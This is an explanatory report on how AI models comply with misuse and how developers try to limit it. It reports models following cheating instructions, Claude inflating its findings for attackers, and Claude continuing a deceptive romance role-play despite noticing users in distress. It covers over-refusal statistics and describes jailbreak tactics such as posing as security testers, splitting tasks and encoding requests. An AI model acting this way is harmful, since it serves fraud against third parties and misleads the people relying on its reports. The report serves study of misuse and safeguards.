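Köbis and colleagues argue that someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the lie to the machine and avoid feeling dishonest, while someone who writes rules has to spell the lie out. The dial's seven settings may also have made it easy to cheat a little, but the main results held when the researchers compared the size of the reported rolls instead.

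People usually instruct language models in words, so the researchers also had 390 participants write instructions for a human helper and for a machine. Only about 25% asked for any cheating, far fewer than with the dial, even though ordinary language let them give vague instructions. Requests for cheating were about equally common for both kinds of helper.

### Human helpers refused more often

The human and machine helpers both nearly always followed honest instructions, but the machines were much more likely to follow instructions to cheat. When told to cheat on every roll, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. Human helpers complied about 25% to 40% of the time across two versions of the experiment, although refusing cost them money. The gap remained when the researchers gave each kind of helper instructions written for the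 other.

A model might treat a die-rolling game as harmless, so Köbis and colleagues repeated the experiment with taxes. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then declared their income and paid a 35% tax on it to the Red Cross. The models' compliance with instructions to declare nothing fell to about 60%, still higher than the human helpers' compliance.

The researchers also tried adding warnings to the models' instructions. The most effective warning explicitly banned misreporting and came directly after the user's request. This worked because the models follow instructions, but whoever writes the ban has to know in advance what kind of cheating to forbid. GPT-4 was easier to restrain than the three newer models. The researchers suggest that developers had trained the newer models more heavily to please users, but they didn't test this.

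All four models are now old, but Anthropic has since tested Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 operating a computer. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), the company found instances of the models knowingly supporting chemical weapon development "in small ways".

### Why a reluctant helper matters

A person who helps with someone else's fraud shares the guilt and often gets little of the profit, so they have a reason to refuse. They may also ask questions or report the plan. A model has no such reason to refuse unless its developer has trained it to.

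A model's compliance matters most for wrongdoing that needs many helpers. Suppose a scheme needs five people and each independently agrees 40% of the time. The chance that all five agree is $0.4^5$, or about 1%. With five machine helpers that each comply 95% of the time, the chance is 77%. Real organisers do better than 1% because they choose accomplices who are likely to agree and can replace anyone who refuses, but finding those people takes time and risks exposure.

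One person with a model can now do work that used to need a team. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a user, probably an independent consultant, who used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform covered all three national mobile networks, with about 25 million SIM cards. At the user's request, Claude removed a warrant requirement from the part that writes reports on individual phone numbers. A team of engineers might have built the same platform, but any of them could have objected or told a journalist.

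People are an imperfect check, because an organiser can deceive them too. Dividing a project into innocent-looking tasks, for example, can deceive both people and models. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive work. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that Russians running a recent propaganda operation set up a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know who they were working for.

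### Spies who posed as security testers

Delegating to a machine can leave more evidence than delegating to a person. AI developers now publish accounts of misuse on their services, but these cover only what the companies detected and chose to publish. Anthropic describes the cases in its September 2026 report as its most notable and novel, so they are a poor guide to how common misuse is or what it usually looks like.

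Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs programs, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, from finding weaknesses to sorting stolen data. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step.

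The operators had to persuade Claude to take part. They claimed to work for legitimate security firms testing their clients' defences, and their software divided the attack into tasks that each looked like routine technical work. Anthropic doesn't say how often Claude refused. The sustained activity led Anthropic to detect the attack in mid-September 2025, and the company banned accounts as it identified them over the next ten days.

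Claude was willing to help, but it often exaggerated what it had found. It sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results.

By September 2026, Anthropic had found similar methods among every type of attacker it investigated, including people working alone. One activist used stolen access keys to run Claude and got into the internal systems of at least 14 of 42 targets, which included European political parties and media organisations.

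### Biological research with two possible uses

Anthropic also describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could lead to medical treatments but might also help develop biological weapons. The company doesn't claim the scientists intended harm. It withheld their names, partly because it was unsure of their aims, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

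| Research | Response | Concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Grant application for work that could make chikungunya virus more dangerous | A safety classifier blocked it | A reseller hid the users' location and the content of their requests |
| Planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Only Anthropic's weakest models helped | Anonymous email address and a server in the United States |
| Grant application on how relatives of smallpox evade the immune system | Claude Opus 5 drafted it in about an hour | A reseller account with a random email address |
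| Collecting and redesigning venom molecules | Claude mostly helped | The user evaded a regional block |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Claude mostly helped | The user evaded a regional block and asked Claude to keep progress reports vague |

In the chikungunya case, the blocked request led Anthropic to investigate. It found a platform that served dozens of life scientists and forwarded requests to another company's model when Claude refused them. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. Claude then wrote much of the code that sent biology questions to more permissive models, because the developer presented the work as a way to reduce over-refusal. Claude would have needed to know what the platform was for to judge that request correctly.

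Anthropic discovered the bird flu researcher the same month, after several weeks and thousands of messages. It judged that Claude gave limited help, mostly clerical support with data analysis and study design. It traced logins on the smallpox-related account to a network it had already banned, and banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for breaking its regional rules.

The classifier let through most of the work in the last three cases by design, because it is meant to keep novices from making known weapons. Blocking that work would be hard without also blocking a lot of legitimate science. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian work.

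### Propaganda, surveillance and false romance

Some harmful projects only require a model to do tasks that look harmless. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China. One used ChatGPT to make comments and images claiming that data centres raise Americans' electricity bills, and the other used it to criticise American tariffs. ChatGPT produced this material because people can have honest reasons to ask for it. The first group's deception was to pose as ordinary Americans when posting it. Both groups used VPNs, which hide a user's location.

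ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident. When a user asked it to design a system for monitoring online opinion, it gave general advice on storing data but no ideas for collecting it. OpenAI doesn't explain how it found the accounts. Most of the posts it identified got little or no engagement.

A Russian operation that OpenAI reported in October 2026 seems to have spread much further, but not mainly because of ChatGPT. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the organisers, who used a fake research centre, mostly had ChatGPT write reports for an unknown superior, and that OpenAI usually didn't see them create campaign material. OpenAI rated the operation Category 5 of six, the first it had disrupted at that level. The rating measures the reach of the whole operation, so it is weak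 evidence of how much the model contributed.

In the clearest example of a compliant model causing harm at scale, Anthropic found that a Chinese company had used Claude to run over 4,700 fake profiles on a network of more than 20 dating apps. The profiles talked to at least 25,000 people during two weeks in April 2026. The apps advertised their conversations as fully human and charged users to continue them. Claude's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing product, and it stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled. In a few cases, including some where users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but continued.

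Claude was more likely to refuse when a request stated its purpose. It refused explicit requests from two Iranian security units to profile people and write propaganda, but Anthropic says its safeguards did not block many of the units' requests for surveillance software.

Developers don't always find misuse by themselves. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) says that after a lead from WhatsApp, the company began investigating a Cambodian group behind romance and investment scams. Anthropic found a Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic after a tip from outside investigators. Misuse that leaves no trace on other services may be much harder to find.

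### What people did after a refusal

These cases show that people misuse models, but they rarely show whether a less compliant model would have stopped anyone. The most useful evidence comes from users who continued after a model refused.

Some users changed their requests. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was developing malware, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently when the user split the work into smaller pieces. In the Central African Republic, a propagandist asked Claude to name real people as militants, which could have provoked security forces to act against them. Claude refused, and the propagandist attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. The resulting article was probably less dangerous, so the refusal may have reduced the harm without stopping the operation.

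Others switched models, and the chikungunya platform did so automatically. The bird flu researcher ended up with models that Anthropic considers unable to do expert-level biology, which is the best evidence in these reports that safeguards limited what a determined user got. But safeguards limit a user much less if they can find another model that is both capable and permissive.

Refusal may also fail because the user doesn't need the model. VPNCentral's *OpenAI Reveals Chinese Hackers Used ChatGPT for Cyber Operations* describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the campaign went ahead, and ChatGPT later edited a report about it.

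OpenAI's broader experience suggests that many users would have had alternatives. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and that their operators were using AI to speed up old methods, not gaining new offensive abilities. Refusal could still make such work slower or more expensive, but measuring that would require knowing how the same people would have done without the model.

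Threat reports probably also miss many of the cases in which refusal works best, because someone who asks once for help with a crime, gets a refusal and gives up leaves little for an investigator to find.

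## Can developers prevent misuse without making models less useful?

Developers can prevent a lot of misuse without making models much less useful to most people. Some measures have reduced harmful answers while making models more helpful, and the best filters interrupt very few ordinary conversations. The loss of usefulness mostly affects people whose legitimate work resembles misuse, such as biologists and security researchers. How much a developer can do also depends on who runs the model, because filters on the developer's own computers don't apply to a copy that someone else has downloaded.

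### How researchers measure over-refusal

Test sets such as XSTest measure over-refusal with harmless questions that look dangerous, for example by asking how to "kill" a computer program. The score means little by itself, because a model that answers everything never over-refuses. A model that refuses everything, on the other hand, gets a perfect score for turning down harmful requests. Researchers therefore report both rates, or the difference between them:

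$$\text{selectivity} = \text{share of harmful requests refused} - \text{share of harmless requests refused}$$

A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones has a selectivity (the difference between the two rates) of 55 points, the same as a model that refuses 60% and 5%. But the first would frustrate many honest users and the second would help many dishonest ones, so selectivity can't replace the two rates.

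These tests also exaggerate how often people run into over-refusal, because researchers choose questions that look suspicious, and most people rarely ask such questions.

### Reasoning about a written policy

A model that follows instructions well can also follow safety rules well, and several kinds of training use this. Older safety training shows a model many examples of good and bad answers and leaves it to infer the rules behind them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how to teach the model the rules directly.

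OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. It puts the relevant part of its safety policy in the prompt and collects answers in which the model reasons about that policy. It then removes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on these examples, so the model has to learn the rules rather than rely on the prompt for them. Finally, it uses reinforcement learning, with a reward model that is given the policy and scores the answers. Nobody has to write or label the answers by hand.

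OpenAI used this method on o1, its first reasoning model. In one published example, a user encoded a request for help hiding a business from the police and told the model not to print the decoded text. o1 decoded the request in its reasoning, recognised the trick and refused. Wei and colleagues had found that GPT-4 answered encoded requests it would refuse in plain English, but in this example o1 applied its safety rules to the encoded request too.

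OpenAI reports that o1 combined resistance to jailbreaks with willingness to answer harmless prompts better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro did. This is evidence that models can improve at both together. But o1 also reasoned better than those models, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from teaching it the safety policy.

*STAR-1* (2025) later applied the same idea to open reasoning models, using about 1,000 training examples based on written policies for eight kinds of harm. The training improved safety scores by an average of 40% on four tests and reduced reasoning ability by about 1%. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) used stronger reasoning models to teach weaker ones and found that larger teachers were better at producing safe answers. More capable models therefore seem better at applying a policy, at least when their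 developers have trained them to do so.

### Deciding whose instructions count

A safety rule is little use if a user can cancel it by typing a new instruction. Developers therefore train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by their source. The developer's instructions come first, then the user's, then any in the web pages or documents the model reads.

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), OpenAI researchers Wallace, Xiao and colleagues used examples to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow lower-ranked text when it agreed with a higher-ranked instruction and ignore it when it conflicted. Defence against attempts to extract the developer's hidden instructions improved by 63%, and robustness to jailbreaks, which were not in the training data, improved by more than 30%. The trained model also refused harmless prompts somewhat more often, mainly those written to resemble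 attacks.

Ranking instructions is most useful against prompt injection, where the attacker isn't the user and has no authority to instruct the model. It helps less against a user whose request breaks no explicit rule, and it can even help a wrongdoer who outranks the victims. The company behind the fake dating profiles that Anthropic found had built a product on Claude and could write the standing instructions, so it had more authority over the model than the people it deceived did. Only a rule from the AI developer, ranked above its customers' instructions, could have protected those people.

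### Giving the safe part of an answer

Refusal training makes the model choose between answering fully and not answering at all. That choice is hard when the same question could come from a student or a criminal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example involving OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model trained to refuse. Two prompts asked for the same technical details about igniting a firework material from a distance. o3 answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the one with slightly more suspicious wording, although the information would have been equally dangerous in both cases.

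Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to judge the safety of their answer instead of the user's apparent intent. The model can answer directly, give general guidance without operational detail, or decline with an explanation and alternatives. OpenAI also changed its policy on wrongdoing to rule out answers that would make harm materially easier, instead of requests that came too close to seeking instructions. The model can now answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods. It should still refuse if the user states a clear intention to cause harm, even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

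During reinforcement learning, each answer gets a score from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, $h$, and another for safety, $s$. The reward is their product:

$$r = h \times s$$

In a made-up example, a detailed answer to a borderline question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, so its reward is 0.2. A bare refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so its reward is 0.1. A general overview scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so its reward is 0.6, and training favours it. This result depends heavily on the safety score. If the grader had rated the detailed answer 0.7 for safety, training would have favoured it instead.

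Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, the first released model trained with safe completions. Automatic graders scored answers to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. In the first comparison, training with safe completions made answers to ambiguous requests safer and left safety about the same for clearly harmless and clearly malicious requests. Safety fell slightly on malicious requests about illegal activity.

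People then compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity without knowing which model had written which. The table shows the share of answers they judged safe and how often they found each model's answer the more helpful of the two, excluding ties.

| Model | Safety training | Judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled model | Refusals | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled model | Safe completions | 90% | 53% |
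| o3 | Refusals | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | Safe completions | 90% | 56% |

The controlled pair is better evidence about the method than the comparison between GPT-5 and o3, because those two models also differed in many other ways. Results from the controlled pair suggest that safe completions can make answers considerably more helpful without making them less safe.

GPT-5's unsafe answers were also less harmful than o3's, which a count of unsafe answers would not show. In a test of 620 biology prompts, automatic graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

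Helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. This was one of the larger gains, but it is less impressive than it looks. A bare refusal scored one point and a response that added safety information scored two, so a model could gain a point just by adding that information to its refusals, without giving malicious users more of what they wanted.

The experiments also graded each answer separately. Someone could split a project into small questions and collect answers that are each general enough to pass, as people have done when a model refused the whole task. And prompts from everyday ChatGPT use are a weaker test than a determined attacker.

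Researchers are also trying to improve refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps a model's decisions about what to refuse but steers its responses towards explanations and constructive alternatives. This could make refusals less frustrating, but an honest user who needed the withheld information would still not get it.

### Filters around the model

A developer can also check conversations from outside the model. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters based on a written list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. A language model uses the list to generate many example conversations in different languages and styles, and the developer trains classifiers on them. One classifier checks the user's prompt, and another checks the model's answer as it is being written and can stop it partway through. Anthropic can add a new threat to the list and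 generate new examples without retraining the main model.

In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, the filters reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They increased the refusal rate in Claude's real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. An earlier version had withstood about 3,000 hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak, but it refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

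A 2026 version, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues), made the filters need much less computing power. A light check screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which reads the question and answer together. This helps against attacks that split a request into harmless-looking fragments, because neither the question nor the answer may look dangerous alone. The new filters refused about 0.05% of real traffic.

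When dangerous conversations are rare, even an accurate filter will mostly block harmless ones. Suppose 10 of every million conversations are dangerous, and the filter catches 9 of them and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest. It will block about 500 harmless conversations, so fewer than 2% of its blocks will be correct. That may be acceptable if it stops a very serious harm, because the filter still allows 99.95% of harmless conversations. But a block is weak evidence that the user meant harm, so a developer who banned every blocked user would mostly ban innocent people.

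Filters are not a complete defence either, since the automated attack in Zhu and colleagues' tests nearly always evaded Anthropic's.

### The cost to biologists

Low rates across all traffic can hide frequent refusals for one group of users. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, put legitimate biology questions to several commercial models. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 33.1% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 32.0%, while Gemini 3.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini refused none. The questions came from a dataset designed to reveal over-refusal, and humans have not yet fully reviewed its labels, so a working biologist would probably meet fewer refusals. Still, the two Claude models' rates are far higher than the figure of less than 1% for all traffic.

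Mahato tested whether adding another filter could protect against misuse without interfering with legitimate questions. Each question first went to a commercial model, which either refused or wrote a draft answer. The filter then checked the draft and could let it through, add a warning, remove part of it or refuse. Mahato decided in advance that the model and filter together should intervene on no more than 20% of harmless questions.

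A filter added after the commercial model can block more answers, but it can't supply an answer the model has refused to write. If the model refuses 33% of legitimate questions, at least 33% will go unanswered whatever filter is added.

For the main test, Mahato used 104 pairs of biology questions. Each pair had one harmless question and one labeled in the dataset as something a model should refuse. He sent them to Claude Opus 4.5 and then to one of two filters. One filter was a Gemini model, and the other looked for certain patterns in the text.

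| Arrangement | Interventions on 104 harmless questions | Interventions on 104 risky questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude alone | 31 | 92 |
| Claude, then Gemini filter | 42 | 92 |
| Claude, then text-pattern filter | 31 | 95 |

Both arrangements exceeded the limit, intervening on 40.4% and 29.8% of harmless questions. Claude alone also exceeded it. The Gemini filter intervened on 11 more harmless questions than Claude alone and caught no more risky ones, though Mahato counted unreadable filter outputs against the filter, which may explain some of the 11. The text-pattern filter caught three more risky questions without intervening on any more harmless ones.

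An earlier test with 47 sets of questions could not show whether either filter could recognise danger, because Claude refused every risky question before it reached them. The two arrangements had selectivities of 51 and 55 points and passed Mahato's criteria, but Claude alone also had a selectivity of 55. Anyone who looked only at the final refusals would have thought both filters worked well.

A filter can also react to the wrong feature. In exploratory work, one version of the text-pattern filter intervened on 72% of legitimate questions, a higher rate than for the risky ones it was meant to catch. Much of this came from a rule that matched numbered steps, which are as common in ordinary laboratory instructions as in dangerous ones.

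Refusal rates can also mislead because an answer marked "redacted" may still contain the dangerous part. Mahato tried to use language models to check how much remained in edited answers, but none was reliable enough. When he asked them to score several qualities together, they correctly judged the direction of an edit 36% to 59% of the time, below the 90% he had required. Asking about one quality at a time worked better. This is a reason for caution about any safety result that relies on automatic graders. Part of the evidence for safe completions does, although human judgments agreed with the graders there.

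These results cover particular models and test questions, and Mahato didn't test the classifiers Anthropic uses in its own products. They are evidence that selective safeguards can still burden legitimate scientists heavily, but they don't show how much those safeguards reduce the risk of a biological attack. Measuring that reduction would require trials with people.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

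Developers can remove documents about dangerous subjects from the training data, so the model can't learn and reveal what they contain. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models without biology text that could help someone make a weapon.

The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology and about as well as ordinary models in unrelated subjects. They still did poorly on the biology questions after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Filtering was therefore far more durable than the defences Brugere and colleagues tested, which a short round of harmful fine-tuning defeated. An attacker who removes a filtered model's refusals still has to supply the missing knowledge.

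The main weakness of filtering dangerous information out of training data is that people can supply it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use such information when it appeared in the conversation. An agent with a search engine might find it on its own, and a larger model might work out some of the missing information from related science.

Filtering training data works better for some dangers than others. A few specialised facts about pathogens are fairly separate from the rest of biology, but writing malware takes mostly the same skills as writing other software, so removing those skills would make the model far less useful to programmers. Even in biology, filtering withholds the information from everyone, including vaccine researchers with an excellent reason to ask.

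### Checking who is asking

Vetted access is meant to avoid that problem by giving most users a model with strict filters, and giving verified laboratories and security teams one that will answer more. Anthropic released one underlying model as both Claude Fable 5.1 and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5.1, which shows how this can work technically.

The case for vetting is strongest when the text of a request doesn't show whether it is legitimate. Defenders and attackers both look for flaws in software, and a medical researcher may ask the same question about a virus as someone planning an attack. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that Anthropic reached this conclusion after finding five cases of research that could have supported biological weapons. The company said that protecting such content would require "account and institutional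 signals to verify user legitimacy", and that it would need to retain some data to notice misuse.

Vetting can also fail. Anthropic concluded from the same five cases that state actors of concern routinely get around its access controls. Checking a user's institution doesn't rule out misuse either, because some of the users in these cases were doing work that a university or government might approve. Vetting is better at keeping out an anonymous novice than a state programme with real laboratories and credentials.

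Vetting burdens honest users with paperwork, delay and some loss of privacy. The burden probably falls hardest on independent researchers, students and people at little-known institutions, who have the fewest credentials to show. A developer could reduce it by asking for proof only when a request involves a restricted subject.

### When anyone can download the model

All of this assumes that the developer controls the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's filters, account checks or monitoring. The model keeps any safeguards it was trained with, such as reasoning about policy or ranking instructions, but a user can weaken them by editing the weights. Some training methods make refusals harder to remove, and the effects of filtering the training data are probably the hardest to undo.

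Safety training can also differ greatly between models. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with several American ones. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also found that agents built on R1-0528 were about 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. All of these models are now old, and compliance alone doesn't show that the answers were useful. But open weights can't fully explain a gap that large, because a developer's choice of safety training affects its open and closed models alike.

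Because an attacker can remove the safeguards, a developer should test what its open model could do without them. OpenAI did this before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, and Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They acted as a well-resourced attacker and trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at breaking into computer systems and at dangerous biology, for which it could also browse the web.

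The resulting model was still less capable than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both areas. It did slightly better than existing open models on some biology tests, but not enough to substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

A test like this measures what a determined person could get from the model, but it has two limits. Attackers may discover better training methods after the release, when the developer can no longer withdraw the model. And comparing a new model with existing ones can justify many releases that each add a little danger, even if together they add a lot.

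### A release held back for its filters

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company had found that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. It had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring and controls.

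Amodei announced a separate delay in the same essay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had pushed back the training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve alignment and make the model harder to steal. The pause on general release depends instead on the filters. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others.

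In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. Safeguards that were good enough for one model might not be good enough for a more capable one. Suppose 2% of harmful requests get past the safeguards and 30% of the resulting answers are good enough to use. A harmful request then has a 0.6% chance of getting a usable answer. If a new model's answers are good enough 60% of the time, its safeguards can let through only 1% of harmful requests if the risk is to stay the same. Better safeguards are more pressing because the jailbreak tax is shrinking, which means an attacker who gets past a strong model's safeguards loses less of the model's ability.

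Delaying a product is expensive, so the pause is good evidence that Anthropic thinks its filters limit what it can safely sell. It is weaker evidence of how well the filters work, because Amodei's statement doesn't include how often they failed or what standard they must reach. Outsiders therefore can't tell how close Anthropic is to ending the pause. Meanwhile, preventing misuse this way keeps the new models from every customer who would have used them, including those whose requests no filter would have blocked.

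## Are alignment and safety separable properties?

Alignment (doing what someone wants) and safety (refusing to help people cause serious harm) are separable in concept, because neither definition depends on the other. They would be separable in mechanism if researchers could change one inside a model without affecting the other, and separable in practice if developers could secure each with its own methods. For example, Anthropic can strengthen its filters without changing what the model behind them is trying to do. The evidence for separability in mechanism and in practice is mixed. Researchers have removed refusals from models that still followed most instructions, but training aimed at one property often affects the other. Some researchers also think that success at alignment makes misuse easier.

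### Trying to do what someone wants

Much of this debate starts from a definition by Paul Christiano, who helped invent training from human feedback. His *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) calls an AI system aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. The definition is about motives, not ability. An assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned if it was trying to get what the person wanted. Knowing more about the person would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano used the more specific term "intent alignment" for this.

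The definition doesn't limit what the operator may want. Christiano's essay doesn't discuss malicious operators, but the definition implies that a system that faithfully helps a fraudster is aligned with the fraudster. A system that understands the request and declines is not aligned with the fraudster, though it may be aligned with a developer who wanted it to decline.

Askell and colleagues made harmlessness part of alignment, so by their standard the fraudster's assistant is misaligned. Christiano considers a broader definition defensible but prefers the narrow one, because broader definitions include problems that he thinks are less urgent and probably need totally different techniques. This is a claim about whether the problems can be separated in practice.

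Safety is also separable from morality. *Safe AI and moral AI* gives the example of an abusive, dishonest chatbot whose behaviour is immoral but safe, because only a few researchers can access it and none of them mind its insults. An AI could also follow a moral standard perfectly and still be dangerous.

Separate definitions say little about real systems, though. Height and weight are different properties, but tall people usually weigh more.

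### Why full alignment might invite misuse

In 2023 the philosopher Simon Friederich argued that alignment itself would make artificial general intelligence (AGI) dangerous. AGI here means future systems that outperform people at nearly all intellectual work. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) sets out the core of his argument. A fully aligned AGI does whatever its operators want. Its capabilities could give them far more power than any present technology gives anyone, and they could use that power to dominate everyone else.

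Friederich argues that even if the first operators mean well, power may corrupt them or worse people may replace them. Laws about who may use the system would help only while other people could enforce them, because the system would not resist an operator who broke them. Friederich compares such a system to an army that puts its leader's wishes above the law.

He also expects the risk of misuse to continue for as long as aligned systems exist, whereas the risk from a misaligned AGI should fall sharply once developers learn how to align one. If the chance of catastrophic misuse were 1% a year, for example, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a century would be $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

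### Aligned with whom, how closely and for how long?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung share the worry but deny that it follows from the definition of alignment. Whether the worry applies depends on what they call the alignment target, the group whose goals the system shares. Suppose an AI system runs a city's traffic lights. If the target is the mayor, the system will jam the streets of a district that voted for someone else whenever the mayor wants it to. If the target is everyone in the city, it has to count that district's interests too. A system aligned with every being whose interests matter morally would have to count all of their interests.

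The reply is logically valid, but it concedes a lot. People want incompatible things, so a system with a universal target would need a way to settle conflicts and would sometimes have to refuse the person instructing it. By Christiano's definition, it would not be fully aligned with that person. The disagreement with Friederich is therefore narrower than it looks, because his conclusion is about systems that obey their operators, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a system that sometimes refuses.

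Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that alignment comes in degrees. A partially aligned assistant might reliably do what its user wants for an hour but lose track of the goal over a month. A fraudster could use it to write a convincing letter, but not to run a long campaign. They think some level of alignment may be enough to prevent AI from taking over without making catastrophic misuse likely. They acknowledge that partial alignment could also combine both dangers, since a very powerful system might only have to obey a malicious user once to cause a catastrophe.

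Alignment can also be static or dynamic. A statically aligned system has goals that match the target's current goals, while a dynamically aligned system updates its goals as the target's change. Suppose a hospital trains a scheduling system to shorten waiting times, and its managers later decide to put the sickest patients first. A statically aligned system would keep shortening waiting times, while a dynamically aligned one would switch to the new priority. But the dynamically aligned system would also sell places in the queue if corrupt managers took over and wanted it to. Static alignment therefore carries more risk of misalignment, and dynamic alignment carries more risk of misuse.

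Current training teaches a model to follow instructions, and so to do whatever the latest prompt asks, but it also uses other feedback to give the model a fairly fixed set of preferences. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung leave open which matters more.

### Do alignment techniques raise the risk in practice?

Although they reject the argument from definitions, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think many current techniques plausibly increase the risk of misuse. An AI system that nobody can direct is hard to use for anything, including crime. Training on human feedback and steering a model's activations both make its behaviour more predictable and useful, for bad goals as well as good ones. Anthropic researchers acknowledged in 2022 that one of their training methods could make it easier to train harmful systems.

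The target of a model's alignment can also change. Ordinary users can try jailbreaks, while designers and anyone who steals or downloads the weights can use the same alignment techniques to give the model new goals. For example, a thief could take a model that was aligned with everyone and realign it with their own goals.

Some evidence from today's models fits this, since ChatGPT wrote far more convincing scam emails than GPT-3 did. But a model with no alignment training isn't safe either. The raw Llama-2-7B answered most harmful requests. Alignment techniques seem to affect how useful a harmful answer is more than whether a model will attempt one. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion about AGI necessarily speculative, and it covers only a few techniques.

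Robustness research, which tries to keep a model's behaviour stable under strange or hostile inputs, may be an exception to the pattern of alignment work making models easier to misuse. It doesn't give anyone finer control over the model, so it has no obvious direct path to misuse. Many policies, such as independent risk assessments before release, could also reduce both misuse and misalignment. Publishing a model's weights is harder to judge, because it helps outside safety researchers but also makes misuse harder to prevent.

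Even if alignment makes misuse easier, it could still make the world safer overall. The philosopher Inchul Yum argued in 2024 that progress on alignment is likely to do more harm than good because it gives malicious people systems they can control. Kirk-Giannini replies in *Is Alignment Unsafe?* that Yum should compare the chance of each harm with alignment to its chance if AI is developed without alignment. Many of the harms Yum lists, such as better surveillance, depend on advances in AI that will probably happen whether or not anyone solves alignment.

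Kirk-Giannini co-developed the alignment strategy that Yum criticised, but he is right that an increase in misuse risk is not enough to show that alignment is harmful on balance. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without alignment the chance of a catastrophe is 10% from misaligned AI and 4% from misuse, and that alignment changes these to 5% and 7%. Ignoring any overlap, the total risk falls from 14% to 12%. If misuse risk had risen to 10% instead, the total would have risen to 15%. Nobody has good estimates of the real figures, so this calculation can't settle the dispute.

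### The AI alignment paradox

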